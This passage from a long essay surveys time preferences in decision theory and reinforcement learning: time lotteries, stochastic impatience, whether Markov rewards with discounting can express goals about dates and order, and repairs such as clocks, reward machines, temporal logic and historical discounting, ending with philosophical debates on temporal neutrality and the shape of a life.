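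In their *Supplement to "Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience"* (2020), DeJarnette, Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva prove that an agent with a falling discount curve likes all time lotteries if and only if the curve is convex. They also prove that the agent cannot dislike all of them, because its discount weight would then have to fall by at least as much at each step as at the step before, and would eventually drop below zero.

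They add that such an agent can be averse to the risk of a reward arriving one step early or late at only finitely many dates. Their proof supports only the weaker claim that any such aversion shrinks towards zero at distant dates. The stronger claim fails if, for example, the discount weight starts at 1 and falls by 0.1, 0.2, 0.05, 0.1, 0.025, 0.05 and so on. The weight never drops below 0.4, but a larger fall follows a smaller one infinitely often, and the agent is averse each time.

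### What people choose

Pan (*Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries*, 2022) credits Chesson and Viscusi (*Commonalities in Time and Ambiguity Aversion for Long-Term Risks*, 2003) with first noticing that discounting implies a preference for uncertain timing. Chesson and Viscusi surveyed business owners and managers, and a majority chose the uncertain date, as discounting implies. Onay and Öncüler (2007) extended the theory to all convex discount curves, but the 146 managers they surveyed tended to prefer the certain date.

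Neither survey settles how people choose when their answers affect what they are paid, so DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, ran a laboratory experiment with real payments. Participants chose between a prize on a random date and the same prize on a fixed date equal to the random date's average. Pan reports that there were 196 participants and that most of them chose the fixed date in most of the questions. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) quotes figures showing that only 2.9% always chose the random date and 12.4% always chose the fixed one.

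Most of the subjects in DeJarnette and colleagues' study chose the certain date most of the time, which is evidence against *expected discounted utility*, the economists' version of maximising expected discounted return. The study also concludes that almost all subjects violated expected discounted utility, but this is weaker evidence, because a single choice of the certain date is enough for a violation and a person who answered at random would almost always make one. Both findings count only against agents that discount. A strictly time-indifferent agent is indifferent in every question, so any pattern of answers is consistent with strict time-indifference.

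Ikink, Roelofs and Figner (2023) also report that people prefer a certain delay of six months to an uncertain delay of either one or eleven, and that they avoid vaguely described delays. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) offers a rival explanation of such choices, in which people compare how fast each option makes their wealth grow rather than its discounted value.

### Which prize should come early?

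The two lotteries described earlier each give an even chance of a parcel or a leaflet, but one has a wait before the parcel and the other has a wait before the leaflet. DeJarnette and colleagues say an agent shows *stochastic impatience* when it always ranks the lottery with the better prize early at least as high as the other.

Temporal γ-indifference compares the same two lotteries when γ is 1, and it requires a tie. In general, if A is the better of two prospects and t is the transition that delays one of them, putting A early is better by

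½ (1 − γ(t)) (u(A) − u(B))

For every pair of prospects, this is zero when γ(t) is 1 and positive when γ(t) is below 1. Strict time-indifference therefore satisfies stochastic impatience only weakly, with a tie, while discounting satisfies it strictly. The axiom of Bowling and colleagues applies to any transition and any two prospects, whereas stochastic impatience is about prizes and dates.

*Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences* (Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva, 2025) gives the example of a choice between two coin tosses, each of which permanently raises a person's consumption. Option A raises it by 20% from today or 10% from next year, and option B raises it by 10% from today or 20% from next year. A stochastically impatient person prefers A. The paper shows that under expected discounted utility, stochastic impatience is equivalent to ordinary impatience,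 which only requires that the discount weight never rise with delay. It also cites an experiment by Lanier, Miao, Quah and Zhong (2020), with assets that paid out on different dates, as evidence that people are stochastically impatient.

People seem to prefer pairing the better prize with the earlier date, which is called stochastic impatience, and also to dislike timing risk. DeJarnette and colleagues prove that, in a very broad class of models, an agent that prefers a certain date to a time lottery even once must violate stochastic impatience somewhere. Pan's restatement of the theorem also assumes *no future bias*, which means that if a small prize soon is exactly as good as a larger one later, delaying both equally never makes the small one better. Constant and hyperbolic discounting both satisfy this assumption.

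The prize of 100 shows how the proof works:

1. Find the prize at step 0 that is exactly as good as 100 at step 5. With γ = 0.9, it is 59.0.
2. Delay both by five steps. With no future bias, 100 at step 10 is at least as good as 59.0 at step 5.
3. By stochastic impatience, an even chance of "100 at step 0" or "59.0 at step 5" is at least as good as an even chance of "59.0 at step 0" or "100 at step 5".
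4. Since "59.0 at step 0" is exactly as good as "100 at step 5", an even chance of the two is also as good as "100 at step 5".
5. In the other gamble, replace "59.0 at step 5" with "100 at step 10", which is no worse. An even chance of 100 at step 0 or step 10 is then at least as good as 100 at step 5 for certain.

The proof doesn't involve adding up rewards and uses only a small part of the independence axiom, so departing from expected utility is not enough for an agent to avoid the conclusion. Pan proves a version with even weaker assumptions, but it covers only small timing risks.

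### Agents that dislike timing risk

An agent can dislike timing risk if it gives up stochastic impatience. DeJarnette and colleagues suggest a small change to expected discounted utility, in which the agent discounts the prize to a value v, then maximises the expectation of an increasing function of v. The table compares three such functions for γ = 0.9. The last column covers prizes of 100 and 50, one at step 0 and the other at step 5.

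| Function of the discounted value v | 100 at step 5, or a coin toss between steps 0 and 10? | Which prize should come early? |
|---|---|---|
| v | Coin toss | 100 |
| log v | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| −1/v | Certain date | 50 |

The agent dislikes timing risk only if its function bends more than the logarithm, but past that same threshold it also wants the worse prize early. Dillenberger and colleagues explain why with an example about income. Option A is a gamble between a 20% rise from today and a 10% rise from next year, which are the best and worst of the four possible outcomes. Option B is a gamble between the two middle outcomes, a 10% rise from today and a 20% rise from next year. An agent that dislikes the wider spread in A enough will choose B, although A has the higher expected discounted utility.

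These functions also show that, for an agent that has one kind of wait and wants its prize sooner, only the upper limit on γ in Temporal γ-indifference rules out a dislike of timing risk. With the logarithm, each wait subtracts about 0.105 from the utility of the prize, as if the agent had a reward of −0.105 for waiting and a discount factor of 1. With −1/v, each wait multiplies utility by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which Memorylessness allows but Temporal γ-indifference does not.

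Stationarity doesn't exclude a dislike of uncertain timing either. Mu and colleagues extend that condition to random delays and ask which certain date is as good as a given random one. The coin toss between steps 0 and 10 is as good as a prize at about step 3.7 for the courier with γ = 0.9, and at about step 6.3 for the agent that uses −1/v, even though both agents rank prizes with certain dates identically. Mu and colleagues prove that a stationary agent can also average several such dates, and it may then like some time lotteries and dislike others. This would fit the 85% of participants who sometimes chose the certain date and sometimes the random one.

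The risk-averse learning agents of Moghimi and colleagues also adjust the discounted return for risk. With γ = 0.9, the milder of their two risk-averse formulas gives the coin toss a value of 36.3, compared with 59.0 for the certain date. Engineers can therefore build an agent that dislikes timing risk, but it no longer maximises expected return.

The other solution that DeJarnette and colleagues propose keeps stochastic impatience and gives up independence across dates. In a model that Selden and Stux developed in 1978, the agent finds the certain amount that would be as good as the gamble at each date, then discounts these amounts and adds them up. Suppose the agent values an even chance of a prize at 40% of the prize. The coin toss is then worth 40 at step 0 and 40 at step 10, which add up to 53.9 after discounting. The agent therefore prefers the certain date, which is worth 59.0, and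 it still prefers to have the better prize early.

The impossibility result does not apply to this agent because step 4 of the proof fails. The agent values "59.0 at step 0" and "100 at step 5" equally, but it values a 50% chance of each at only 47.2. This lower value is hard to defend as a view about the prizes, since either one is worth 59.0 to the agent.

Pan keeps independence and stochastic impatience but drops the assumption of no future bias. In Pan's model, the agent's discount rate rises with delay, and applying a suitable function to the discounted value makes the agent dislike not knowing when a reward will come. The evidence for no future bias is mixed. The familiar preference reversals, in which people switch to the larger prize when both prizes are delayed further, support it, but Pan cites several experiments in which people switched the other way.

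High risk aversion alone is a poor explanation of the laboratory results. A model by the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, common in finance, has separate parameters for risk aversion and for the willingness to shift consumption between dates. DeJarnette and colleagues prove that enough risk aversion makes an agent in this model dislike timing risk, but that the amount required grows without limit as the prize shrinks relative to ordinary consumption, and prizes in experiments are usually small.

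### Learning the outcome sooner

Disliking timing risk is different from wanting to know the outcome early. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the courier gets 100 at step 10 or nothing, and the owner can announce the result at step 1 or at step 10. Some people would want to hear at step 1 even if they could do nothing with the news. David Kreps and Evan Porteus gave the standard theory of this preference in 1978. In their theory, the agent ranks *temporal lotteries*, which specify when each uncertainty is resolved as well as the possible prizes. The agent can therefore value the same coin toss differently depending on when it learns the result, even if the prizes, their dates and their probabilities don't change.

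Bowling and colleagues rank probability distributions over histories. If the courier's observations don't include the announcement, both arrangements give equal probability to the histories "ten waits, prize" and "ten waits, nothing". The arrangements are then the same lottery, so no ranking can put one above the other. If the observations do include the announcement, the histories differ, and the courier can prefer to hear early.

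Markov rewards then limit what form this preference can take. If an announcement has a reward of 1, a discounting courier wants it sooner, but a strictly time-indifferent one does not care when it comes. A strictly time-indifferent courier can still prefer early news if its ignorance is visible, for example because a light stays on until the announcement. If each wait with the light on has a reward of −0.1, earlier news means fewer penalties. Any reward-maximising agent can also want early news because acting on it, say by recharging when no prize is coming, changes the rewards it collects.

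In the Epstein–Zin model, the parameter values that economists usually choose imply a very strong preference for early news. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) cite a calculation that the agents in one well-known model of this kind would give up 31% of their lifetime consumption to have all uncertainty resolved early. Earlier figures came only from simulations and introspection, so they ran an experiment to measure directly how much people would give up. Dillenberger and colleagues show that the same parameter values make the agent choose option B in the example about income. They regard the preference for early news and the preference for option B as independent ideas, but in this model both depend on how far risk aversion departs from its value under expected discounted utility.

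Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019), in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, state that no existing model combines consistent plans, indifference to when uncertainty is resolved, and separate attitudes to time and risk. Expected discounted utility does not separate the two attitudes, and the Epstein–Zin model does not provide indifference to when uncertainty is resolved. The date-by-date model of Selden and Stux generally does not produce consistent plans, but Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) find an exception for a consumer who saves and invests. With standard forms of the two attitudes, that consumer's plans are consistent exactly when the certain return that is as good as the risky portfolio is not random in any period.

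## Can a clock or a memory remove the limit?

The courier cannot want a parcel at exactly the third step, because all of its waits look alike, nor can it want one left turn and one right turn, because its reward at the second junction ignores what it did at the first. For finite tasks, both limits come from how we described the courier's experience, and scalar reward itself imposes no condition on time. The remaining question is how much a designer must add to that description, and what drawbacks the additions have.

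### Rewards for the whole past

As the first section showed, a reward that can depend on the whole past can equal the change in utility at each step. Such rewards can represent every preference that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with no extra condition on time.

The essay *Utility versus Reward function* proves a similar equivalence for an agent that knows how many steps it has left. The proof fixes a default policy and gives the agent, after each step, a reward equal to the change in its expected utility if it followed that policy from then on.

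The recipe can fail when the future is endless. In the essay's example, an agent with two actions gets a utility of 1 if it only ever takes the first and 0 if it ever takes the second. If the default is always to take the second, the expected utility under the default is 0 at every step, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to pursue the utility of 1. Making the default always to take the first action solves this case, because the agent then loses 1 the first time it takes the second action.

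Other goals cannot be expressed by any reward. Suppose a customer wants deliveries never to stop for good, with a utility of 1 if there are infinitely many and 0 otherwise. If some rewards added up to this utility, a long enough run of waits would always bring the total below ¼, and a long enough run of deliveries would always bring it back above ¾. A courier that alternated such runs would deliver infinitely often, but its total would never converge to the required utility of 1. The Markov Reward Theorem concerns finite histories, so this example does not contradict it.

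The more practical objection is that the courier would need about 5.2 billion such rewards, instead of three, for shifts of up to twenty steps. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. Workable repairs therefore keep only part of the history.

### A clock

Suppose the courier also observes the step number. "Deliver at step 1" and "deliver at step 3" are now different transitions, so they can have different rewards. If delivering at step 3 has a reward of 1, every other transition has a reward of 0, and γ is 1, the courier wants to deliver at exactly step 3. This reward is Markov, so the courier satisfies Temporal γ-indifference.

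The clock works because each transition now includes its date. Without a clock, putting a wait before a delivery delays the delivery. With one, putting "wait at step 1" before "deliver at step 3" does not change the delivery date. The courier is still strictly time-indifferent in the formal sense, since reordering these dated transitions would not change the return. But a history in which step 3 comes before step 1 cannot happen, so the indifference never affects a choice.

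A clock also allows an agent to dislike timing risk. If a prize is worth 100 at step 0, 90 at step 5 and 50 at step 10, the courier prefers getting it at step 5 for certain, worth 90, to a coin toss between steps 0 and 10, worth 75 on average. A clock also allows the students' dinner choices, in which they moved the French dinner from the second weekend to the first when there was a lobster dinner on the third. Suppose the French dinner is worth 1 on the first weekend and 1.1 on the second, the lobster is worth 2, and eating at home is worth 0. Every discount factor is 1 except the one for a French dinner on the second weekend, which is 0.8. Without the lobster, the later French dinner is better, with a total of 1.1 against 1. With the lobster, the earlier one is better, because 1 + 2 = 3 is more than 1.1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.7.

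But a clock does not help the customer who wants one left turn and one right turn, because it reads the same at the second junction whichever way the courier turned at the first.

For a twenty-step shift, the courier with a clock needs 60 rewards instead of three. For the third-step customer, the clock needs only four readings: one, two, three and later. A clock that runs forever has infinitely many readings, whereas Bowling and colleagues assume finitely many observations, though they suspect that their results extend to a countable infinity. A courier that keeps a separate estimate for each transition also learns more slowly, because it learns nothing about deliveries at step 4 from deliveries at step 3, even though the street and the parcel may be the same.

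A clock also makes it harder to infer rewards from someone's choices. The algorithm of Bowling and colleagues measures a discount factor by having a person judge histories that repeat a transition. With a clock, the customer would have to judge an impossible history in which the third step happens twice.

### Leaving the record to the designer

The courier doesn't need to see the clock. Bowling and colleagues use the term *objective goals* for the case in which a designer holds the preferences and sends the rewards. A designer with a watch can reward a delivery at step three even if the courier doesn't know the time. They let the designer discount the rewards before sending them, so the designer also has to keep track of the running product of the discount factors.

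This arrangement makes the goal expressible, but the courier may be unable to act on it. Suppose it has one parcel and no clock or memory. It can only deliver with some fixed probability p at each step, so it succeeds with probability p(1 − p)². This is highest when p is one third, where the courier succeeds 4/27 of the time, or about 15%, while a courier that can count to three succeeds every time.

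Bowling and colleagues also let the designer's observations include the state of a small machine that tracks the relevant past, so temporal γ-indifference has to hold only after the designer has attached some suitable machine. They report that Abel and colleagues used such a construction in 2022 to solve the problem of taking each of two actions once.

### Reward machines and temporal logic

A *reward machine* is a device of this sort, with a finite number of internal states, a rule for moving between them after each transition, and a Markov reward function for each move. A machine for the customer who wants only one parcel needs two states, "no parcel yet" and "parcel received". A parcel earns 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, and a recharge earns −1 in both. With γ = 1, the machine represents preferences that no Markov reward could express without it.

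The agent has to learn what to do for each combination of its surroundings and the reward machine's state. A machine with two states at most doubles the number of situations, while one that distinguishes all twenty steps of a shift multiplies it by twenty. No finite machine can keep checking for ever that the numbers of deliveries and recharges stay equal. A reward machine can count steps, but it cannot measure how long a step lasts. *About Time* therefore uses timed reward machines, which have clocks for elapsed time, and gives the agent explicit actions for waiting. The learning method keeps a table of values for the environment combined with the timed machine, so more precise timing requires a larger table.

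In *linear temporal logic*, a designer writes a goal as a formula. The basic statements are about single transitions, and the designer combines them using "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and the temporal words "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". "Next, next, deliver" means a delivery at the third step, and "no recharge until a delivery" fixes an order. The agent maximises the probability that the formula is true. It needs memory here too, to track which parts of the formula have already come true.

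*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, it determines whether one method can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every finite environment. It finds no method that can express nearly everything and is also easy to optimise with current techniques.

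Reward machines can do everything that ordinary Markov rewards can, but they cannot replace temporal logic. Suppose the courier must go forever without dropping a parcel. A courier with a 0.1% chance of a drop at each step is certain to drop one eventually, so it scores 0 on the formula "never drop", while a perfect courier scores 1. Under a reward machine with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for the first drop, the careless courier loses only about 0.01. Subramani and colleagues prove that, for reward machines, tiny changes in a policy always make tiny changes in its value. They assume a constant discount factor below 1, which matters because with γ = 1 the expected penalty would approach 1.

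A temporal logic formula is either true or false, so it cannot rank a parcel above a leaflet and a leaflet above nothing when a courier can secure any of the three for certain. Long-run average reward can express some rankings that neither reward machines nor temporal logic can. However, it cannot express a preference about what happens at the third step, because the rewards in any finite stretch of steps do not affect the average.

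Subramani and colleagues prove that an arbitrary function of a discounted return can express everything that an arbitrary function of the whole history can, which is surprising because a sum of rewards is usually said to lose information about time. Suppose a wait has a reward of 0, a delivery 1 and a recharge 2, with γ = 0.1. The return of "wait, wait, deliver" is 0.01, and that of "deliver, wait, wait" is 1. The digits record the whole history in order, so a designer can define a utility that is 1 whenever the second decimal place is 1. However, such a function can change abruptly between nearby returns, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive methods are too hard to optimise in general.

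Their comparison covers only stationary policies, to match common learning methods, and they warn that other policies could give substantially different results. This restriction is serious for goals about time, because agents that can act on the date or the past may be the ones a designer wants to compare.

### A running total

For some goals, the only thing that matters about the past is how much the agent has earned. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study agents that are risk-averse about their total return. Such an agent might prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists represent this attitude with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the total grows, such as its logarithm.

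Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards with the same constant discount factor of at least 0.5 rank all histories the same way, their returns differ only in scale and zero point. So the second return cannot be the logarithm of the first, because with a logarithmic return, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent already has.

The difficulty disappears if the state includes the running total, since the reward can then be the change in utility at each step. Without discounting, the total takes relatively few values. A courier with rewards of 10, 0 and −1 can have at most 231 different totals after twenty steps, because only the numbers of parcels, waits and recharges matter. But with γ = 0.9, each of the 3.5 billion possible twenty-step histories has its own total. (If two totals were equal, the first pair of rewards that differed would have to differ by a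 multiple of 9, and no two of these rewards do.) An exact discounted total is therefore a complete record of the past, and a practical agent would have to round it.

One kind of risk aversion needs no memory if discount factors may depend on the transition. Let the utility of an undiscounted total G be 1 − e^(−0.1G). Then a parcel worth 10 has a reward of 0.63 and a discount factor of 0.37. Two parcels give a utility of 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.86, which matches the formula for G = 20. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes a constant discount factor. But a recharge, which is worth −1, would need a factor of about 1.11, and Temporal γ-indifference does not allow that.

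A designer can also tailor the reward to a single environment. If the agent can reach each state by only one path, the state identifies the whole past, so the designer can assign any utility to the end of each path. This requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward may produce different behaviour in another one.

### A penalty for variance

Bowling and colleagues give an example in which the agent maximises the mean of its total reward minus a penalty for the variance, a measure of how widely the total may spread. A random event first gives the agent 0 or 1. The agent then chooses between an action that pays 1 and an action that pays 0. If the first two outcomes are equally likely, the scores are:

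| Plan | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score with penalty weight 1 | Score with penalty weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Always take 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Take the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the same as the first reward | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

If the penalty weight is λ, always taking 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25λ, so compensating for the first reward scores higher once λ exceeds 2. To compensate, the agent must remember the first reward. No Markov reward can make compensation the only best plan if the second choice looks the same after either outcome.

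Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to Temporal γ-indifference and propose to overcome it by adding to the state. This diagnosis is incomplete, because the variance penalty also violates independence. With λ = 4, a certain total of 1 scores 1, and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.5. Mixing each of these half and half with a certain total of 2 reverses the preference. The first becomes an even chance of 1 or 2, which scores 0.5, and the second becomes a 75% chance of 2 and a 25% chance of 1, which scores 1.

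Adding memory to the state cannot turn this goal into a reward, because any ranking by expected return satisfies independence, whatever the state contains, and this goal does not. A reward defined on the richer state can only reproduce the best plan for this problem, for example by giving the agent 1 for choosing the opposite of the first reward.

Memorylessness holds for this goal. A guaranteed first reward adds the same amount to every score and leaves the variance unchanged, so it never affects the ranking of what follows. Temporal γ-indifference fails because it compares mixtures, and the link between the two conditions depends on independence. The agent compensates only because the first reward is still uncertain when it plans. If it recalculated after receiving a 1, it would take the second 1 as well, because a guaranteed 2 scores higher than a guaranteed 1.

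The repair does work for a closely related goal. Suppose a customer wants the total to be as close to 1 as possible, and assigns a utility of 1 to a total of 1 and a utility of 0 to totals of 0 and 2. These preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and favour the same compensating plan. If the state includes the total so far, the reward for earning 1 can be 1 when that total is 0 and −1 when it is 1.

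### Combining objectives with different discounts

The need for memory can arise even when every part of a goal has a Markov reward. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that can either work or play at each step. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure lies mostly in the present. Work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted sums:

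| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Work for ever | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But if the agent repeats this calculation at every step, it gets the same answer each time and plays for ever, which is the worst plan in the table. The agent violates memorylessness because it prefers "play, then work for ever" to "work for ever", but reverses that preference when a step of play comes before both.

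Pitis proves that this problem is general. The theorem assumes that each objective, and the combination, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and that the combination is indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is. It also assumes that the method of combining them works for any set of objectives and that each objective can affect the result. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights.

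Such a sum cannot have a single discount factor for each step. If two futures are equally good for work but differ in play, adding a step before both halves the difference between them, so the sum needs a factor of 0.5. If they are equally good for play but differ in work, the same step leaves nine tenths of the difference, so the sum needs a factor of 0.9. The conflict disappears only when the objectives have equal discounts. Pitis mentions one other way out, finding an "objective" time preference and imposing it on everyone, but leaves open whether one exists.

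Under the proposed fix, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor after each step. If both weights start at 1, after one step play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. With no further discounting, playing at the second step is worth 0.25 and working is worth 0.27, so the agent keeps to its plan. This adds one number per objective to the state, whereas a record of the whole past grows exponentially with its length.

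Pitis presents this as remembering past play, but a clock would be enough in the example. After n steps the weights are 0.5ⁿ and 0.9ⁿ, whatever the agent has done. The agent needs a record of its actions only if the discount factors depend on them.

The fix doesn't determine the discount factor of the combination. It could be the highest of the separate factors, for instance, and Pitis calls the choice a normative question. Pitis also raises a deeper objection to the fix, which is that an agent with consistent plans forever acts on the preferences it had at its first step, even if its own preferences, or those of the people it serves, have since changed.

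As a compromise, Pitis proposes *historical discounting*, in which the old weights gradually give way to current ones. A number η from 0 to 1 sets how much of the old weights survives each step. In a test, the agent's taste shifted over ten steps from ordinary play to play that is rewarding only after a long break:

| η | What the agent does | Value by the standards of the first step |
|---|---|---|
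| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.9, the first step loses only about 3% of the value it could have had, and the later taste still eventually prevails. But the agent is somewhat inconsistent, so no fixed reward function over histories describes it.

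### How much of the past is enough?

The repairs so far start from a memory that a designer has chosen. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* instead derives the memory from the preferences, for tasks with a known last step. It treats two pasts as the same if they end in the same physical state, give every plan for the future the same value, and remain equivalent after any further step is added to both.

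This rule gives small memories in the courier example. If customers value only what is still to come, a customer who wants a single parcel needs to know whether it has arrived, and a customer who wants a left and a right turn needs to know which came first. The third-step customer needs the four clock readings.

One of the paper's examples is a person who enjoys consumption only to the extent that it exceeds what they are used to. Suppose the level they are used to moves halfway towards their latest consumption at each step. If it starts at 4, consuming 4 and then 8 brings it to 6, and so does consuming 8 and then 6. Both histories have the same effect on everything that follows, so this one number can replace the whole record. Wealth and beliefs about the world can summarise the past in the same way.

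The paper proves that this memory is the smallest that lets the agent evaluate plans one step at a time. Any other sufficient memory must draw at least the same distinctions. It can still be large, since an agent whose preferences treat every past differently must remember the entire history. An agent may also need to remember facts that don't affect its preferences but do affect what it can do, such as whether it has spent its money.

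These results cover a wider range of preferences than those of Bowling and colleagues, because they do not require independence. For example, the Epstein–Zin model needs no memory in this framework, but its agents do not maximise expected return. A small memory therefore does not guarantee that a scalar reward can express the goal.

### Is the limit only one of description?

Whether a reward is Markov depends on what we count as a transition. If transitions contain enough of the past, every agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms over finite histories maximises some Markov reward. Scalar reward by itself therefore does not prevent an agent from preferring a date in the middle. That constraint comes from leaving dates out of the transitions, so anyone who states it has to say which observations they assume. For an agent whose state contains its whole past, as a language model's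 state contains the whole text so far, the constraint may exclude nothing.

Once the observations are fixed, however, an observer can test the constraint. A few rewards and discount factors determine how the courier ranks billions of histories, and a single choice can show that the description is wrong. But if the reward may depend on the whole past, the description allows every preference about time and so cannot predict any of them. Even someone who knows the utility of every history but one cannot infer the last.

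Any description that leaves out part of the past also excludes some goals. The clock does not record which way the courier turned, and a reward machine with ten states cannot distinguish eleven kinds of past. A designer has to know that a date or an earlier action matters before including it. Skalse and Abate point out that most methods for learning a reward from people's behaviour or judgements fit a Markov reward. If the inputs to such a method omit the date, it cannot represent the customer's preference for a parcel at exactly the third step, however much data it has.

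## Would a rational agent have to accept the condition?

Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and few people would want an agent to have those preferences. If Temporal γ-indifference were a requirement of the same kind, it would exclude only confused goals, and a designer would lose nothing by accepting it. Philosophers and economists have defended several similar-sounding principles about time, but each implies the condition only with a further assumption that a rational agent can reject.

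### Neutrality between times

*Temporal neutrality* is the view that the date of a good or harm is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, finds this view in Adam Smith, whose impartial spectator sees a person's present and future at nearly the same distance. Henry Sidgwick made "equal and impartial concern for all parts of one's conscious life" central to the rational pursuit of pleasure. John Rawls held that we have no rational ground to care more about something merely because it comes earlier or later.

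Rawls's wording implies that discounting is irrational. A courier with γ = 0.9 prefers a reward of 10 now to 11 at the next step, only because of when the rewards come. Yet this courier satisfies Temporal γ-indifference, so an agent can satisfy the axiom without being neutral about time.

Callender reports that philosophers commonly dismiss it as irrational to discount the future, while economists accept discounting if the rate is constant. Neither Samuelson nor Frank Ramsey, two founders of the economists' model, thought people ought to discount this way. The model became a standard of rationality only after Strotz's work on consistent planning.

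Callender argues that the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Delaying both options by the same amount never changes a constant discounter's choice, so the choice does not depend on when the present is. If neutrality requires only that, constant discounting is neutral. But Rawls also objected to favouring the earlier of two dates, and Callender accepts that a stronger form of neutrality would rule out all discounting.

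Constant discounting looks odder when we extend it to the past. With γ = 0.9 per year, a pleasure ten years ahead has a weight of 0.35 and one ten years ago a weight of 2.87, so the agent cares most about its most distant past. Many people instead care less about past pain than future pain. In a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, a patient wakes in hospital, unable to remember whether a long, painful operation took place yesterday or a shorter one is due tomorrow. Many people would rather have had the long one. A discounting agent's return gives the most weight to its earliest rewards, but this never affects a choice, because the agent can't change rewards it has already received.

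Discounting has a better defence when the future is endless. Suppose even-numbered generations have good lives and odd-numbered ones have bad lives, and we then make the first generation's life good too. This helps one generation and harms none, so the new future seems better. But both futures contain endlessly many good and bad lives, so we could turn one into the other by rearranging the generations. If no such rearrangement affects how good a future is, the two must be equally good. Pitis cites results showing that no rule can both favour every improvement of this kind and treat all generations equally. The problem does not arise for finite histories, which are all the Markov Reward Theorem covers.

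### Does neutrality make order irrelevant?

An agent can accept neutrality in its strong form, reject discounting, and still consistently care about the order of events. Reordering events changes which come before which as well as their dates, and neutrality applies only to the dates.

An agent can be fully neutral about time and still care about the order of events. Suppose an insult is worth −5 and an apology 2, with 3 more if the apology comes after the insult. "Insult, apology" is then worth 0, and "apology, insult" is worth −3. If waits are worth nothing, adding any number of them before, between or after the two events leaves both totals unchanged. No date has a special status, and the agent ranks the two sequences the same way at every point in time.

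An agent violates Temporal γ-indifference if an insult raises the value it places on a later apology from 2 to 5 but leaves the value of a later parcel unchanged. The condition requires a single factor for the insult, whatever follows it, but the apology would need a factor of 2.5 and the parcel a factor of 1.

Callender makes the same point about whole lives. Someone may prefer a life that goes from rags to riches over the reverse and still count as neutral, because the preference does not depend on the person's current stage of life. The philosopher David Brink's version of neutrality explicitly allows this, since it treats the timing of a good as unimportant except where timing contributes to the value of the whole life.

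We need *separability* over times to get from neutrality to indifference about order. Separability is the assumption that what one time contributes to the total does not depend on what happens at other times. With separability and some technical conditions, the value of a life is a sum over its moments, and neutrality then gives every moment the same weight. But neutrality gives no reason to think that the value is a sum. Temporal γ-indifference is a form of separability, since it rules out interactions between an event and particular later events.

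### The shape of a life

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, argues that the value of a life is not separable. Suppose a person's well-being over four twenty-year periods is 2, 4, 6 and 8, rising from a deprived childhood to a peaceful retirement. Another life has the same amounts in reverse, so both add up to 20. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, the falling life totals 18.1 and the rising life 16.3. Velleman thinks that most people would judge the rising life to be better. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, calls this the shape of a life hypothesis.

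One reply is that people who prefer the life that improves have not accepted that the totals are equal, perhaps because they assume that adults' joys and miseries are more intense than children's. Velleman doubts this, because people asked for their reason would more likely say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. Velleman adds that if the value of a life were the sum of the well-being in it, a happy childhood would count permanently toward the total, and the early years would already limit how well or badly the life could turn out. Someone who holds that view can accept this consequence, since an unhappy childhood does leave fewer years for happiness.

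Another explanation, which Velleman finds in Michael Slote's work, is that goods count for more when they come late in life. A discount factor above 1 would produce this preference. Velleman imagines a politician who must choose between ten years of success in their thirties and ten in their fifties, knowing nothing else about their life. Velleman suspects the politician would be indifferent. The politician would prefer the late success only after learning that it would be the culmination of a slow rise and that the early success would come before a collapse.

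Velleman compares two lives in which ten troubled years of marriage come before lasting happiness. In one, the couple divorces, and the person remarries and regards the first marriage as a dead loss. In the other, the first marriage matures, and the person comes to see the bad years as its foundation. Velleman judges the second life better, but because well-being is the same at every moment in both, no set of weights on dates can rank one life above the other.

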